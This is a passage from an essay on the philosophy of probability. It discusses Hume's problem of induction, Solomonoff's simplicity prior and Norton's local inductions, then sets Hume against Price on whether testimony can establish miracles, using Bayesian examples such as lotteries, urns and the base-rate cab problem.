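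Ben's case illustrates this. After a million successes, conditionalisation requires him to be 99 per cent sure of a failure. If he had no reason for his prior, it is hard to see why he ought to hold this belief rather than reconsider the prior. Howson could retreat to the weaker reading and keep his comparison with deduction, since someone who deduces an absurdity may also give up a premise instead of accepting the conclusion. Probability would then still determine which beliefs fit together, but it would no longer determine what anyone should infer from experience, so it would fall well short of solving Hume's problem.

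### Simplicity as a prior

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) proposed a prior that was supposed to suit every problem. Wrinch and Jeffreys had favoured simple laws without an exact general measure of simplicity, and Solomonoff's work of 1964 supplied one. A string of a thousand 9s has a short description, namely "a thousand 9s", whereas the shortest description of a thousand random digits is usually the digits themselves. To make this exact, we choose a universal computer, one that can run any program, and measure the complexity K of a hypothesis by the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that generates its predictions. The hypothesis then gets a prior weight of

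2^(−K).

Each extra digit halves the weight, so a hypothesis whose program is ten digits longer starts out 1,024 times less probable. Every hypothesis that a computer can represent has a weight above zero, including the law that all ravens are black. Evidence then changes these weights according to Bayes's theorem.

Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that this method "solves the problem of inductive inference". Their best evidence is a theorem about its errors. If some computable process generates the observations, the total error that the method can expect to make, over an endless series of predictions, is at most proportional to the complexity of that process. For a simple world the total is small. It is finite for any computable world, so the errors must eventually die away. The method also penalises many artificial hypotheses of the kind Ben preferred. A program for "success until press 739,154,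 then failure" has to contain that number, which takes about twenty binary digits, so the hypothesis starts with roughly a millionth of the weight of "always success". (A change after exactly a million presses has a shorter description and loses less.)

One argument for treating simpler hypotheses as more probable is that this preference follows from indifference between programs. Suppose all 1,024 strings of ten binary digits are equally probable programs. If the computer needs only the first three digits to produce a certain output, the other seven can be anything, so 128 of the strings produce it and its probability is 1/8, or 2^(−3). An output that needs seven digits comes from only eight strings, so its probability is 1/128. Shorter programs get more weight because they leave more digits free to vary.

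This result is elegant, but it uses the principle of indifference, so we have to ask again why we should treat these possibilities as equal. The length of a program depends on the computer. For any string of digits, however irregular, somebody could design a universal computer with that string built in, so that a program one digit long would print it. Rathmanner and Hutter exclude such machines as unnatural, but they admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of a natural machine, and that choosing the most natural one as the standard would be circular. They answer that the choice matters only for short series of observations, since the predictions of any two machines converge as evidence accumulates. This convergence has the same limitation as before, because however many observations we have, there is some universal computer on which the simplest continuation is one we would all consider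 absurd.

We could prefer our usual programming languages because hypotheses that can be described briefly in those languages have generally done well, but this defence relies on induction. Bernoulli defended the simple path of a comet in the same way, by appealing to what people have seen of nature.

The mathematics contains a similar dependence. Rathmanner and Hutter also give a limit on the errors still to come after some observations, and it depends mainly on how complex the true process is for someone who already has those observations. In their example, the process repeats one very complicated picture, which takes about a million binary digits to describe. After a single viewing, the limit on future errors falls from something like a million to a very small number, because a short program can copy the picture. But they state plainly that the limit is small only if the future does resemble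 the past. If the process is about to do something quite different, the record gives little help. So the theorem shows how well the method does in a uniform world, and leaves open whether we live in one. (The weights are also impossible to compute exactly, so in practice people can only approximate the method.)

### Norton's local inductions

The arguments so far are attempts to find a single set of rules that fits every subject. Norton, in *Why Not Bayes*, denies that there is one. He argues that any logic of induction must exclude some things that could happen without contradiction, or it would never take us beyond what we have observed. The logic is therefore right for a subject only if the facts of that subject match its restrictions, and no informative fact about uniformity holds everywhere. Nineteenth-century philosophers looked for a general principle of the uniformity of nature, but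 in his view every candidate was either false or so heavily qualified as to be empty.

Norton accepts Bayes's theorem where the facts support its use. Bayes's table is a clear case, because its level surface and the throw of the ball supply both the prior and the chances. Without such facts, he thinks, the calculus produces unsupported conclusions. One example is the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's argument about why there is anything at all. He argues that there is only one possible world with nothing in it and infinitely many with something, so if all are equally probable, the probability that nothing exists is zero. Another example is a version of the doomsday argument. Suppose we know only that the world has lasted t years, and treat t as equally likely to be any year of its total life of T years. The likelihood of our evidence is then 1/T. If total lives of t years and 10t years were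 equally probable beforehand, it is now ten times as probable that the world is about to end as that it will reach ten times its present age. Norton regards both conclusions as far too strong for the evidence, and he is surely right.

He also holds that probabilities cannot represent complete ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about two incompatible possibilities, A and B, might have as little reason to believe "A or B" as to believe either one alone. But the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the probabilities of A and B, so all three can be equal only if they are zero. If this is correct, Bayes went wrong in the Scholium before he reached the choice between equal frequencies and equal sequences, because no probability distribution could express what he meant by absolutely no knowledge. A Bayesian can answer that a person still has to decide which bets to accept, and that probabilities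 represent those decisions even when the person has very little to base them on.

Norton and Howson both say that induction needs premises about the world. For Howson these premises are the priors, and the same logic applies to whatever priors a person has. For Norton the facts also determine whether probability is the right logic to use. His account describes scientific practice well. A chemist may trust a melting point after measuring one pure sample, because samples of a pure substance are known to behave alike, but a doctor has less reason to generalize from one patient, because patients are known to differ.

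Hume would ask how the chemist knows this about pure substances. It is a fact about all samples, including untested ones, so it must come from induction, supported by further facts that also go beyond what anyone has observed. Norton can say that each inference has its own support and that none relies on a universal principle of uniformity. This is an improvement on one large circle, but it doesn't help Price's newcomer, who has no background facts to start from.

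### What the axioms leave open

For any record of past results and any probability of a success tomorrow, some set of prior probabilities obeys every axiom and gives that probability. None of these writers needs to deny this simple theorem about the limits of the calculus. Suppose a record of a thousand sunrises had a prior probability of 0.001. If "a thousand sunrises and then another" had a prior probability of 0.0009 and "a thousand sunrises and then none" had 0.0001, the probability of another sunrise given the record is 0.9. Exchanging the two figures makes it 0.1.

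So the record of past sunrises and the axioms of probability do not together favour another sunrise, and something else has to connect tomorrow with the days before it. De Finetti and Howson leave this to a person's own judgement, Rathmanner and Hutter to a measure of simplicity, and Norton to facts about the particular subject. Williams and Stove hoped that counting samples would be enough, but their argument works only if the past is a fair sample of the whole. Hume's argument has held up well on this point through more than two centuries of later mathematics.

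## Is unbroken experience a proof against a miracle?

In his essay on miracles, Hume relies on the kind of inference he had said no reasoning supports. He counts uniform experience as a "full proof" against any event that would violate a law of nature. In a 1761 letter to the Scottish minister Hugh Blair, quoted by Earman, he says this proof is "full and certain when taken alone, because it implies no doubt", whereas every probability implies some doubt. Price replied in 1767 that experience, however uniform, never removes all doubt.

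### A million tides

Suppose all we know about the tide is that it has come in on time a million times in a row. High tides are a little over twelve hours apart, so this would take about 1,400 years. Price reuses his calculation for the solid and finds a probability of 0.5105 that the odds in favour of the next tide coming in on time are better than 1,400,000 to 1, and 0.5352 that they are worse than 1,600,000 to 1. We therefore have very good reason to expect the next tide, but no proof that it will come, "nor the least reason to believe that it will always happen".

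By the rule of succession, the probability that at least one tide will fail in the coming year is about 1 in 1,400. Price remarks that we are more certain that Alexander or the Roman Empire existed, which we know from testimony, than that the tides will continue for another year. So in his view testimony can make us more certain than unbroken experience of nature can.

People who know that tides follow the Moon and the Sun have reason to be more confident than these figures suggest. But that knowledge also comes from experience, so it makes a failure less probable, not impossible. Price is right that uniform experience leaves some chance of an exception.

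The calculation supports miracles less than Price wanted. It implies that some tide will probably fail in the next few thousand years, but a witness reports that a particular tide failed on a particular day, and the probability of that is only about one in a million. Under Bayes's assumptions, a failed tide would also be just a rare result, like drawing a black ball from a bag of mostly white ones, and not a sign that God had acted.

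Elsewhere in the dissertation Price explains miracles differently. He says that superior beings may sometimes intervene, and that their actions need not violate a law of nature any more than human actions do. Someone who catches a falling stone, for example, has not broken the law of gravity. If miracles happen in this way, their probability depends on what such beings want to do, and nobody can calculate that from the number of tides observed.

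### Different from experience, or contrary to it?

Price also objects to calling a miracle "contrary" to experience. He imagines seeing a storm stop at a man's word. His earlier experience of storms would be unchanged, so he would have seen something different from that experience but not contrary to it. Past storms show only what happened on other occasions, and Price calls their evidence about this one "entirely negative". He therefore rejects Hume's description of the case as a contest between two opposite experiences.

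Price is right that a million tides arriving on time are consistent with a late one. But past experience is consistent with any future, as Hume had pointed out in his argument on induction. If this meant that past cases were no evidence against an exception, they would also be no evidence for the next regular case. If the probability that the tide will come in is 1,000,001/1,000,002, the probability that it will not is 1/1,000,002, and Price cannot rely on the first figure while dismissing the second. He partly concedes this when he allows that experience provides "a presumption against" the event before anyone testifies to it.

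Price quotes a better objection from William Adams, a clergyman who had already answered Hume. Adams says that our own experience "goes back but a little way" and that we learn the rest from testimony. Hume says that nobody has observed a dead man return to life in any age or country. He could know this only from reports, and some people have reported seeing it. To call experience uniform, he has to assume that those reports are false.

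Vanderburgh (2005), in *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability*, discusses a reply by the philosopher Peter Fosl, who thinks Hume needs only the weaker premise that the evidence for the laws of nature is the strongest and most uniform we have. This avoids the circularity but changes the argument. A vast number of undisputed cases with a few disputed exceptions is very strong evidence, but it is not obviously a proof by Hume's own definitions, because a proof leaves no room for opposition.

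### A probability of zero

Earman gives Price's complaint a modern form by attributing a version of the straight rule to Hume. The ordinary rule sets the probability that the next A is a B equal to the proportion of observed As that were Bs. Earman thinks Hume went further and held that once people have observed enough As, and all of them were Bs, the probability that every A is a B is 1. (How many are enough would be a question for psychologists.) A miracle is an exception to a law established in this way, so under this rule its probability is 0.

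If the prior probability of an exception is zero, no evidence can raise it, because the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose we obtain evidence that is a trillion times more probable if the exception happened than if it did not. Someone who began with odds of one to a billion on the exception should now give odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favour, but someone who began at zero would remain there, even after seeing the event.

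Earman's example is the search for proton decay. Physicists have observed enormous numbers of protons, the positively charged particles in atomic nuclei, without confirming that a single one has decayed. If they followed the rule, they would be certain that none ever will. But they have spent a great deal of time and money searching for decay, which makes sense only if they give it some probability above zero. Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, also noted the irony that Hume, on this reading, is much less sceptical about inductive conclusions than Price, who gave exceptionless laws no probability.

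Parts of the essay support this reading. Hume asks why it is "more than probable" that all men must die, and answers that such events agree with the laws of nature. He also praises the French Cardinal de Retz for rejecting a story that a man had regained a lost leg. Hume says the cardinal saw no need to disprove the testimony in detail because it "carried falsehood on the very face of it".

A defender of Hume might say that proton decay would reveal a deeper law and so would not be a miracle. Hume did say that with enough testimony philosophers ought to accept an eight-day darkness and look for its causes. But testimony can persuade them only if they already gave the darkness a probability above zero. So Hume's example conflicts with the rule that Earman attributes to him.

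### The Indian prince

Hume took his Indian prince from a story that John Locke told in 1690. A Dutch ambassador informed the king of Siam that in Holland water sometimes became hard enough to bear an elephant. The king answered that he had believed the ambassador's other strange tales, but was now sure the ambassador was lying. The king was wrong even though his experience of water was uniform. Critics could ask why people who have never seen the dead return are in a better position to reject reports that someone did.

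The first edition of Hume's essay, in 1748, did not mention the problem. Philip Skelton's *Ophiomaches* (1749), which Hume had read in manuscript, implicitly criticised this omission, and Hume added the prince in the 1750 edition. He then wrote a further note. Earman reports that it reached the printer too late to go in its proper place and was printed on the last page with an apology.

Hume gives different answers in the paragraph and the note. In the paragraph, he says that the effects of frost were "not contrary" to the prince's experience, though they did not conform to it either. Earman agrees with George Campbell, who criticised Hume in 1762, that this distinction is sophistical. Water turning solid seems as contrary to the prince's experience as a dead man's return is to ours. In the note, Hume relies instead on the difference in climate, since nobody in Sumatra had seen water in a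 Muscovy winter.

On one reading of the note, a miracle must contradict the experience of all mankind, not just one person's. But Earman points out that if human beings first lived in a hot part of Africa, there was a time when nobody had seen ice. The experience of all mankind would then have been a full proof against ice. The prince also could not use the experience of people in cold countries without accepting their testimony, which he was trying to assess.

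On another reading, experience counts as uniform only within the same circumstances. But no two occasions are alike in every respect, so we have to know which differences matter. The prince did not know that temperature affects whether water is liquid, and people learn such things by induction. Hume also cannot forbid inferences beyond the range already observed, since every induction goes beyond it in time, in place or in some other respect.

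Hume also argues in the note that ice has no analogy, because water hardens all at once as it cools instead of thickening gradually. Earman replies that the prince had presumably seen vapour condense and molten metal set. But he concedes that analogies are easy to find, and that a believer could compare resurrection with recovery from a catatonic state.

The two cases still differ, because the prince had observed water only within a narrow range of temperatures, while people have observed death in every climate, at every age and from countless causes. This is a good reason to think a resurrection much less probable than the prince should have thought ice. But the difference is one of degree and does not justify certainty.

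Price used the example of the king of Siam against Hume, although both he and Hume's note drew much the same lesson from it, that a change of circumstances can change the result. Price added that we are no more obliged to think that the course of nature is the same in all ages than in all climates. If God's intervention is a new circumstance, as frost was for the king, then ordinary deaths show little about what happens when God intervenes. Hume could answer that uniform experience would at least show that such interventions are extremely rare, and that a believer still needs evidence that one took place.

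### Proofs that fall short of certainty

Hume allows that one proof can outweigh another, and he told Blair that "there are degrees of this species" of argument. This makes no sense if every proof confers a probability of 1, because no probability is higher than 1 and an event and its non-occurrence cannot both have it. Earman accepts that weighing proofs by the probability calculus would require Hume to drop the straight rule.

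Vanderburgh argues that Hume never thought a proof from experience was infallible. Such a proof gives moral certainty, which is enough for belief and action, but it concerns a matter of fact and so might be mistaken. Hume admits that the sun might not rise tomorrow and that the next loaf might not nourish us. This is convincing as an account of what Hume meant.

Vanderburgh also claims that giving miracles a probability of zero would make them logically impossible. That is wrong, since on Bayes's uniform prior an exceptionless law has a probability of zero but is still possible. This mistake does not affect the objection about proton decay, because no evidence can raise a prior of zero, whether or not the event is logically possible.

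Vanderburgh claims, more boldly, that Hume's probabilities do not follow the mathematical calculus at all. He builds on work by Dorothy Coleman, who places Hume in a tradition that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen called Baconian, after Francis Bacon. In the mathematical calculus, zero means disproof, so if guilt has a low probability, innocence has a high one. On the Baconian scale, zero means only lack of proof, so guilt and innocence can both be near zero when there is little evidence. Vanderburgh finds the same outlook among medieval lawyers, who counted a single witness as half a proof and required two for a conviction.

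Hume's habit of subtracting the weaker evidence from the stronger fits this tradition better than it fits the probability calculus. On a die, five faces count against a six and one counts for it. Subtracting leaves a balance of 4/6 against, whereas the probability of not throwing a six is 5/6. Hume's figure is wrong as a probability, but it is a reasonable measure of how far one side outweighs the other, since evenly balanced evidence gets zero instead of one half.

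A Bayesian may reply that beliefs that break the rules of probability lead people to accept bets they are certain to lose, like the two rain tickets that cost £120 and pay £100. Vanderburgh answers that this argument assumes beliefs have numerical strengths. Scientists consider the Big Bang theory much more probable than its old rival, the steady-state theory, but they rarely say how much more.

This is a fair reply, but Hume's difficulty can be stated without numbers. If no testimony could outweigh uniform experience, nobody could learn from others that a law they had trusted has an exception. If Hume allows that some testimony could, he has to compare it with uniform experience, because that experience alone does not settle the matter.

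Vanderburgh in effect accepts the comparison. He presents Hume's conclusion as a general judgement about laws and witnesses, like a sensible person's refusal to investigate every UFO report, and admits that it could be mistaken. Robert Fogelin, another of Hume's defenders, stays closer to the probability calculus and considers Hume's position broadly Bayesian, though mathematically naive. On either view, a full proof is fallible, and miracles differ from marvels only in degree. Hume then has a strong presumption against miracles, but not the decisive argument he promised at the start of his essay.

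### Are Hume and Price each consistent?

Earman does not think Hume contradicts himself by relying on induction after denying that anyone can justify it. Hume doubts that inductive practice can be justified, but when he talks of proofs he is discussing the form that practice takes.

But this does not settle how strong the evidence from unbroken experience is. Hume and Price both expect the next tide, but they disagree about how much doubt should remain after a million tides. Hume's argument on induction supports Price. If a change in the course of nature is conceivable and no reasoning rules it out, experience cannot guarantee that it will not happen. Hume's arguments on induction and miracles are therefore consistent only if a full proof can be wrong, which is another reason to accept Vanderburgh's reading of "proof".

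Price needs past experience to be a good reason to expect the sun to rise and the tide to come in, but his reply to Hume on miracles also needs that experience to leave room for exceptions. These positions are consistent, because a probability can be very high without being 1. But each regular case that strengthens his argument for induction weakens his argument about miracles.

Price also needs exceptions to the usual course of nature to be rare. A calmed storm can be a sign of divine power only if storms do not usually stop at a person's command. Price therefore needs a strong presumption against miracles almost as much as Hume does, and his defence of miracles depends on whether testimony can overcome that presumption.

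### The letter and the second edition

When the two men met, Price apologised for the tone of his book. Hume answered in his letter of 18 March 1767 that no apology was necessary. He contrasted Price's "unusual Civility" with the manners of William Warburton, the Bishop of Gloucester, whose school preferred words like "Rogue, Rascal, and Blockhead". He said Price had treated him as "a man mistaken, but capable of Reason and conviction".

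Hume was being generous. Stigler compares the two editions of the dissertation. In the first, Price calls Hume's objection "a poor though specious sophism", but in the second, of 1768, he says only that it is "founded on false principles". He explains in the introduction that accusing opponents of bad faith adds nothing to an argument and only irritates them. His view of the objection had not changed. Price also called Hume a writer of such genius that he was above Price's praise. Earman thinks Price was returning a compliment in the second edition, but Stigler quotes the remark from the first, so Price had probably written it before he received Hume's letter.

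Interpreters disagree about what Hume meant when he wrote in a letter that Price's case was "perhaps solid". Earman thinks Hume was implicitly accepting Price's use of mathematical probability, although he doubts that Hume read Bayes's essay or could have followed it. Vanderburgh thinks Hume was merely returning Price's courtesy. The letter is too vague to show which of them is right.

Earman also suggests that Price may have caused Hume to revise his essay. In 1748 Hume wrote that testimony to a miracle can never amount to a probability, let alone a proof. He later changed "can ever possibly amount to" to "has ever amounted to", replacing a claim about all possible testimony with one about the historical record. Earman dates the change to 1768, the year after Price's book, but he considers the connection uncertain because Hume had from the beginning included a footnote limiting his claim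 to religious miracles.

The date is probably wrong. The list of variants printed with the essay in Earman's own book gives "can ever" only for editions E and F, and the 1768 edition appears to be P. If so, Hume made the change before Price published anything on miracles. According to the same list, Hume's one relevant revision after 1768 was to move into the main text a footnote that limited his claim. Price may have prompted that revision, but the only evidence is the timing.

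## Can a witness overcome any improbability, as Price claimed?

Price says he wrote the dissertation chiefly to point out one "fundamental error" in Hume's essay. He takes Hume to mean that we should reject a report whenever the event was less likely beforehand than the testimony was to be false. Price replies that we rightly believe reports of extremely improbable events every day, and that "improbabilities as such do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth".

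### Why Price trusts witnesses

Hume had traced our trust in witnesses to our experience of how often they are right. Price answers that this trust does not come only from a record of past cases, like the one that leads us to expect the tide when we do not know its causes. If it did, we would have to count how often people had told us the truth and how often they had not, and calculate as we do for any induction. But a single conversation can convince us that a man is honest, even if we have never checked anything he said. We also feel a regard for truth in ourselves, and Price thinks every rational being must have it, because anyone who perceives moral distinctions has a reason to recoil from lying.

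Hume could reply that we learn from experience which kinds of character and manner go with honesty. Price's principle also does not show how often vanity or fear overcomes the regard for truth, and it does not rule out honest mistakes. We therefore still have to ask how probable a false report is, and Bayes's theorem uses that probability in the same way whatever its source. Price says that his main objection would hold even if all trust in testimony came from experience.

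### Newspapers, lotteries and a ball in the dark

Price imagines a witness who is right ten times for every time he is wrong, and who reports that someone succeeded when the odds were a hundred to one against it. On Price's reading, Hume would have us compare the two figures and reject the report. Price thinks the report makes the odds ten to one in favor of success, whatever they were before.

He then imagines a newspaper that is right two times in three and prints nine uncommon stories, such as that a certain person is alive in his hundredth year or that a woman has given birth to triplets. If we rejected all nine because such events are rarer than newspaper errors, we would be treating a source that is right six times in nine as though it were never right.

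A lottery provides much greater improbabilities. Officials can draw 50,000 tickets in 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 50,000 orders, a number with more than 213,000 digits. Any particular order is therefore almost unimaginably improbable, yet we accept an ordinary report of the order drawn.

Price's most exact example is a witness who never lies but whose senses deceive him one time in ten. Someone takes a ball in the dark from a heap of white and black balls, and the witness reports that it was black. Price says the odds are nine to one that it was black, whether the heap held 67 white balls and 33 black, 90 and 10, or 99 and 1. The proportions in the heap do not affect anyone's eyesight, and Price says testimony is only "sense at second-hand".

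### The lottery

Bayes's theorem supports Price about the lottery. Suppose officials draw one of N tickets, and a witness who is right nine times in ten names number 79. When he is wrong, he is equally likely to name any of the other tickets. There are two ways in which he could have come to say "79":

- Number 79 won and he named it correctly. The probability of this is 1/N × 9/10.
- Another ticket won, he made a mistake, and he happened to name 79. The probability of this is (N − 1)/N × 1/10 × 1/(N − 1), which is 1/N × 1/10.

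A true report of 79 is nine times as probable as a false one, so the probability that 79 won is 9/10. The number of tickets makes no difference, because adding tickets makes both kinds of report rarer by the same factor.

The odds form of the theorem shows how strong this evidence is. With 1,000 tickets, the witness names 79 with probability 9/10 if it won and 1/9,990 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8,991, which turns prior odds of 999 to 1 against into odds of 9 to 1 in favour. A witness who is right nine times in ten can provide evidence far stronger than nine to one.

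Millican's *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* (2025) uses a similar lottery example against Hume. A newspaper clerk takes down the winning number by telephone and sometimes gets it wrong. On the most natural reading of Hume's maxim, a reader who finds his own number in the paper should not believe it unless the paper makes mistakes less often than that number wins. That is absurd, as Price had said. The maxim counts all the paper's possible errors against the report, but only an error that produced this number could have misled this reader.

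### The black ball

The same calculation counts against Price when the witness has to report one of two colours. Suppose someone draws 1,000 times from the heap of 99 white balls and one black, putting the ball back each time. On average, ten of the balls drawn are black, and the witness calls nine of them black. The other 990 are white, and he calls 99 of these black by mistake. So he reports black 108 times, and the probability that such a report is correct is 9/108, or 1/12.

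| Heap | Probability of black after the report, according to Price | According to Bayes's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 67 white, 33 black | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 90 white, 10 black | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 99 white, 1 black | 0.90 | 0.08 |

Price argued that the same proportion of reports would be true for every heap, because the danger of a mistake was the same. That is correct for all the witness's reports together, since he is right in 900 of the 1,000 draws. But he is right in 891 of his 892 reports of white and only nine of his 108 reports of black, so the average overstates how often his reports of black are true.

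As Millican points out, Price starts from the probability that a witness will deliver a true report and then seems to treat it as the probability that a given report is true. The first is a direct probability and the second is an inverse one, and the confusion is surprising in the man who published Bayes's essay. Millican thinks Hume made a related mistake when he supposed that a kind of testimony has a fixed strength of its own, which we can weigh against the improbability of any event.

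The lottery and the heap give different results because a mistaken witness to the lottery could name any of the losing tickets, so he will seldom name 79 by mistake. In the heap, whenever he is wrong about a white ball, he reports black. Making black balls rarer therefore makes true reports of black rarer and false ones slightly more common.

Price's example of a die depends on what kind of report the witness gives. A witness who is wrong as often as he is right reports that a particular side came up twice in two throws. The odds against this were 35 to 1, and Price says that the report makes it an even chance. Price is right if the witness names one of the 36 possible results and, when wrong, is equally likely to name any of the other 35. But if the witness only answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether that side came up twice, and is right half the time whether or not it did, his "yes" is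 no more informative than a coin toss and leaves the probability at 1/36.

Many everyday reports are more like the lottery. Price discusses an example of Campbell's, in which a ferry has crossed a river safely 2,000 times and someone then reports its loss. By the rule of succession, the odds against a loss on the next crossing were 2,001 to 1. Suppose people would report a real loss nine times in ten, but falsely report the loss of this ferry after only one safe crossing in 100,000. The likelihood ratio is then 90,000, which makes the odds that the ferry has sunk about 45 to 1. We are right to believe the report, because people hardly ever invent the loss of a particular boat.

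### Laplace on extraordinary facts

Laplace worked through both kinds of case in chapter 11 of his *Philosophical Essay*, which Earman reprints. An urn holds 1,000 numbers, and a witness who deceives one time in ten announces that someone has drawn 79. If the witness has no reason to prefer one false number to another, the probability that 79 was drawn is 9/10. But if the urn holds 999 black balls and one white, and the witness announces white, the probability that the ball is white is only 9/1,008, less than one in a hundred. With a million balls, it is 9/1,000,008. Laplace concluded that the more extraordinary the reported fact, the more probable it is that the witness is lying or mistaken.

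Laplace added that "some authors" had denied this, arguing that an extraordinary fact looks just like an ordinary one to the person who sees it. Price had argued this way, though Laplace does not name him. According to Laplace, these authors imagined one witness who saw a man dead a fortnight ago and another who saw the same man alive yesterday. Neither report is strange in itself, but together they imply that a dead man returned to life. The authors asked why we should trust the reports less because of what they imply together.

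Laplace answered with an example of two urns, A with a million white balls and B with a million black ones. Someone draws a ball from one of the urns, puts it in the other, and then draws a ball from that second urn. One witness reports that the first ball was white, another reports that the second was white, and each tells the truth nine times in ten. Each report on its own has a 9/10 probability of being true. But both can be true only if a white ball was moved from A to B and then drawn from among a million black ones. Laplace calculated that the probability that both are true is 81/18,000,082, or about one in 222,000. If the witnesses had been watching separate pairs of urns, the probability would have been 81/100.

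The example also shows a difficulty in Price's distinction between the improbable and the impossible. Price allowed that an event's apparent impossibility counts against a report of it, but he denied that improbability as such does. On his view, a report of a black ball would have a probability of 9/10 if there were one black ball among a million, and that probability would suddenly drop to zero if someone took the ball away. Laplace treated the impossible as the limit of the extraordinary, so that the value of the testimony falls gradually towards zero as the event becomes less probable. This is much more plausible, and it is consistent with the theorem.

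Testimony can still make improbable events credible. Earman shows that for any witness who sometimes mistakes black for white, or lies about it, we can add enough black balls that we shouldn't believe his report of white. But for any finite number of black balls, a sufficiently reliable witness's report would make white more probable than not. With one white ball in a million, he would have to call black balls white less than about once in a million times. So for any event with a prior probability above zero, some possible witness could make it more probable than not, but no single fallible witness could do this for every such event.

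Earman thinks that whether a miracle is more like the ticket or the ball depends on the case. If someone reports that a man walked across a lake, we have to ask what else the witness might have seen, such as an empty lake or a man hanging from a balloon by invisible wires. We also have to ask how often each of these would have led to the same report, which the rarity of walking on water does not tell us.

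### What does "right nine times in ten" mean?

Price could still defend his figure for the heap by saying that he meant something else by it. Sherry (2005), in *Bayes's Theorem and Reliability*, distinguishes two senses in which a witness can be reliable. In the first, when a ball is black he usually says it is black, and when it is white he usually says it is white. In the second, when he says a ball is black, it usually is. If Price's witness is right nine times in ten in the second sense, a ball he reports as black has a 9/10 probability of being black by definition, and we do not need Bayes's theorem.

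This reading does not fit what Price says about the heap. Suppose the witness recognises nine in ten of the black balls, and we want nine in ten of his reports of black to be true. With 67 white balls and 33 black, he can mistake at most about one white ball in 20 for black. With 99 white and one black, he can mistake at most one in 990. His eyesight would have to improve as black balls became rarer, but Price insists that the danger of being deceived stays the same.

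The reading fits Price's newspaper example much better. He explains that he means evidence that people have found to be true two times in three "in cases where there were great odds against an event". Such evidence is true two times in three in those cases, which he admits is "so plainly true as to be trifling". The improbability of the stories does not reduce the figure, because the figure already accounts for it.

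To apply this to miracles, Price would need to know how often miracle reports have been true, which is what he and Hume disagree about. If he used a newspaper's record with centenarians and triplets instead, he would be assuming that miracle reports are true equally often, and a critic has no reason to grant this. Everyone agrees that triplets are born somewhere every year, so newspapers have a steady supply of true stories about them. Nobody can assume a similar supply of miracles without already assuming that miracles happen.

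Price fairly points out that experience has taught us to trust testimony about things that seemed very improbable beforehand, but most of those things were like lottery results, in that something of the kind was bound to happen and a false report was unlikely to name the same one. Sherry gives another reason for caution about transferring a witness's record from one kind of case to another, which is that a single success rate can depend on the mixture of cases in the test. A witness who recognises half the blue cabs he sees and 85 per cent of the green ones is right about 80 per cent of the time if 15 per cent of the cabs are blue, but only 67.5 per cent of the time if half of them are.

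### Owen and Cohen on prior probabilities

Sherry's cabs come from a well-known experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In their scenario, 85 per cent of a city's cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue. A cab is involved in an accident, and a witness who identifies either colour correctly 80 per cent of the time says it was blue. Most people put the probability that it was blue at about 0.8. With the proportion of blue cabs as the prior, Bayes's theorem gives 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.17), or 0.41. Psychologists call the proportion of blue cabs a base rate, and the mistake of ignoring it the base-rate fallacy.

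Owen (1987), in *Hume versus Price on miracles and prior probabilities*, interprets the dispute between Hume and Price as an early version of this controversy. He distinguishes a witness's reliability, P(the witness reports the event | the event happened), from the credibility of the testimony, P(the event happened | the witness reports it). Owen argues that Hume was a good "proto-Bayesian", because he held that credibility depends on both the witness's reliability and the event's prior probability. Sobel (1987), in *On the evidence of testimony for miracles*, also gives a Bayesian interpretation of Hume and answers Price's objections.

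Owen is right about Hume's general principle. Hume saw that the same witness deserves less belief when he reports something rarer, and the heap example shows that this can be true even of an honest witness. But the lottery example shows that the prior and the witness's reliability, in Owen's sense, are not enough to decide how much to believe a report. We also need the probability that the witness would have reported this event if it had not happened. Hume's principle, as he stated it, does not distinguish this from the general probability that the witness is wrong.

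L. Jonathan Cohen, who named the Baconian tradition, argued in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981) that the people who answered 0.8 had not made a mistake. He imagined a patient who has one of two diseases, the first of which is nineteen times as common as the second. A test that is right for 80 per cent of patients with each disease indicates the second. Taking the base rate into account gives a probability of 19/23 that the patient has the first disease. Cohen thought that the patient should nevertheless choose the treatment for the second. He said that hospital administrators may want the largest number of correct diagnoses overall, but a patient is concerned with his own case.

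This is unconvincing if the patient knows nothing else that sets him apart. Of every 23 patients with his result, only four have the second disease, and caring about his own case gives him no reason to think he is one of the four. The legal scholar Alex Stein objects more mildly that experimenters should not insist on one method of reasoning when more than one is sound. That may excuse the people who answered 0.8, but someone betting on the colour of the cab still has to choose between 0.8 and 0.41.

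Cohen's position is stronger where the base rate comes from the wrong group. Sherry notes that jurors could reasonably change their prior if they heard that blue cabs have more accidents or are more common in that part of town. A follower of Price can similarly say that ordinary deaths are the wrong group if God intervened. But anyone who says this is arguing for a different prior, and so concedes to Hume and Owen that we need one.

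### Wonders and the temptation to deceive

Price said that improbability matters chiefly because it stirs what he called "the principles of deceit". People enjoy attracting attention and exciting wonder, so a marvellous story gives us a reason to suspect the person who tells it. If we heard that the first ticket drawn in a lottery was number 1,500, we would believe it at once, but we would hesitate over number 1, although it was just as likely to be drawn first. If a man said he had heard the lottery officials draw numbers matching his age, the day of the month and the year, one after another, we would scarcely believe him. If he told us only the numbers and we noticed the coincidence ourselves, we would not have that reason to doubt him.

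Bayes's theorem explains these examples. Someone who invents a result is more likely to choose number 1 than number 1,500, so false reports of number 1 are more common. Laplace calculated the effect for a witness with a stake on number 79. If such a witness names 79 in one out of nine of his false reports, instead of one out of 999, the probability that it won falls from 0.9 to 0.075. Price's examples show he understood that a report's credibility depends on how often people would make it falsely. He overlooked that honest mistakes can also concentrate on one answer, as they do when there are only two colours.

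In his 1993 article, Earman points out that this concession gives a Bayesian follower of Hume all he needs. Suppose the prior probability of a miracle is one in a hundred million. A religious enthusiast who did not see a miracle is surely more likely than that to report one, whether because someone deceived him or because he hopes to convert others. If so, his report does not make the miracle more probable than not. This argument depends only on how common this kind of false report is, so it does not require us to distrust reports of improbable events in general.

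A witness's other stories also affect his credibility. McGrew (2012), in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, discusses a man called Henry who tells one tall story after another about unrelated events. Each story supports only the event it describes, but all of them support the hypothesis that Henry is a liar. A witness who reports a single improbable event has not given us this reason to distrust him, so our distrust of people like Henry does not show that we should dismiss every report of an improbable event.

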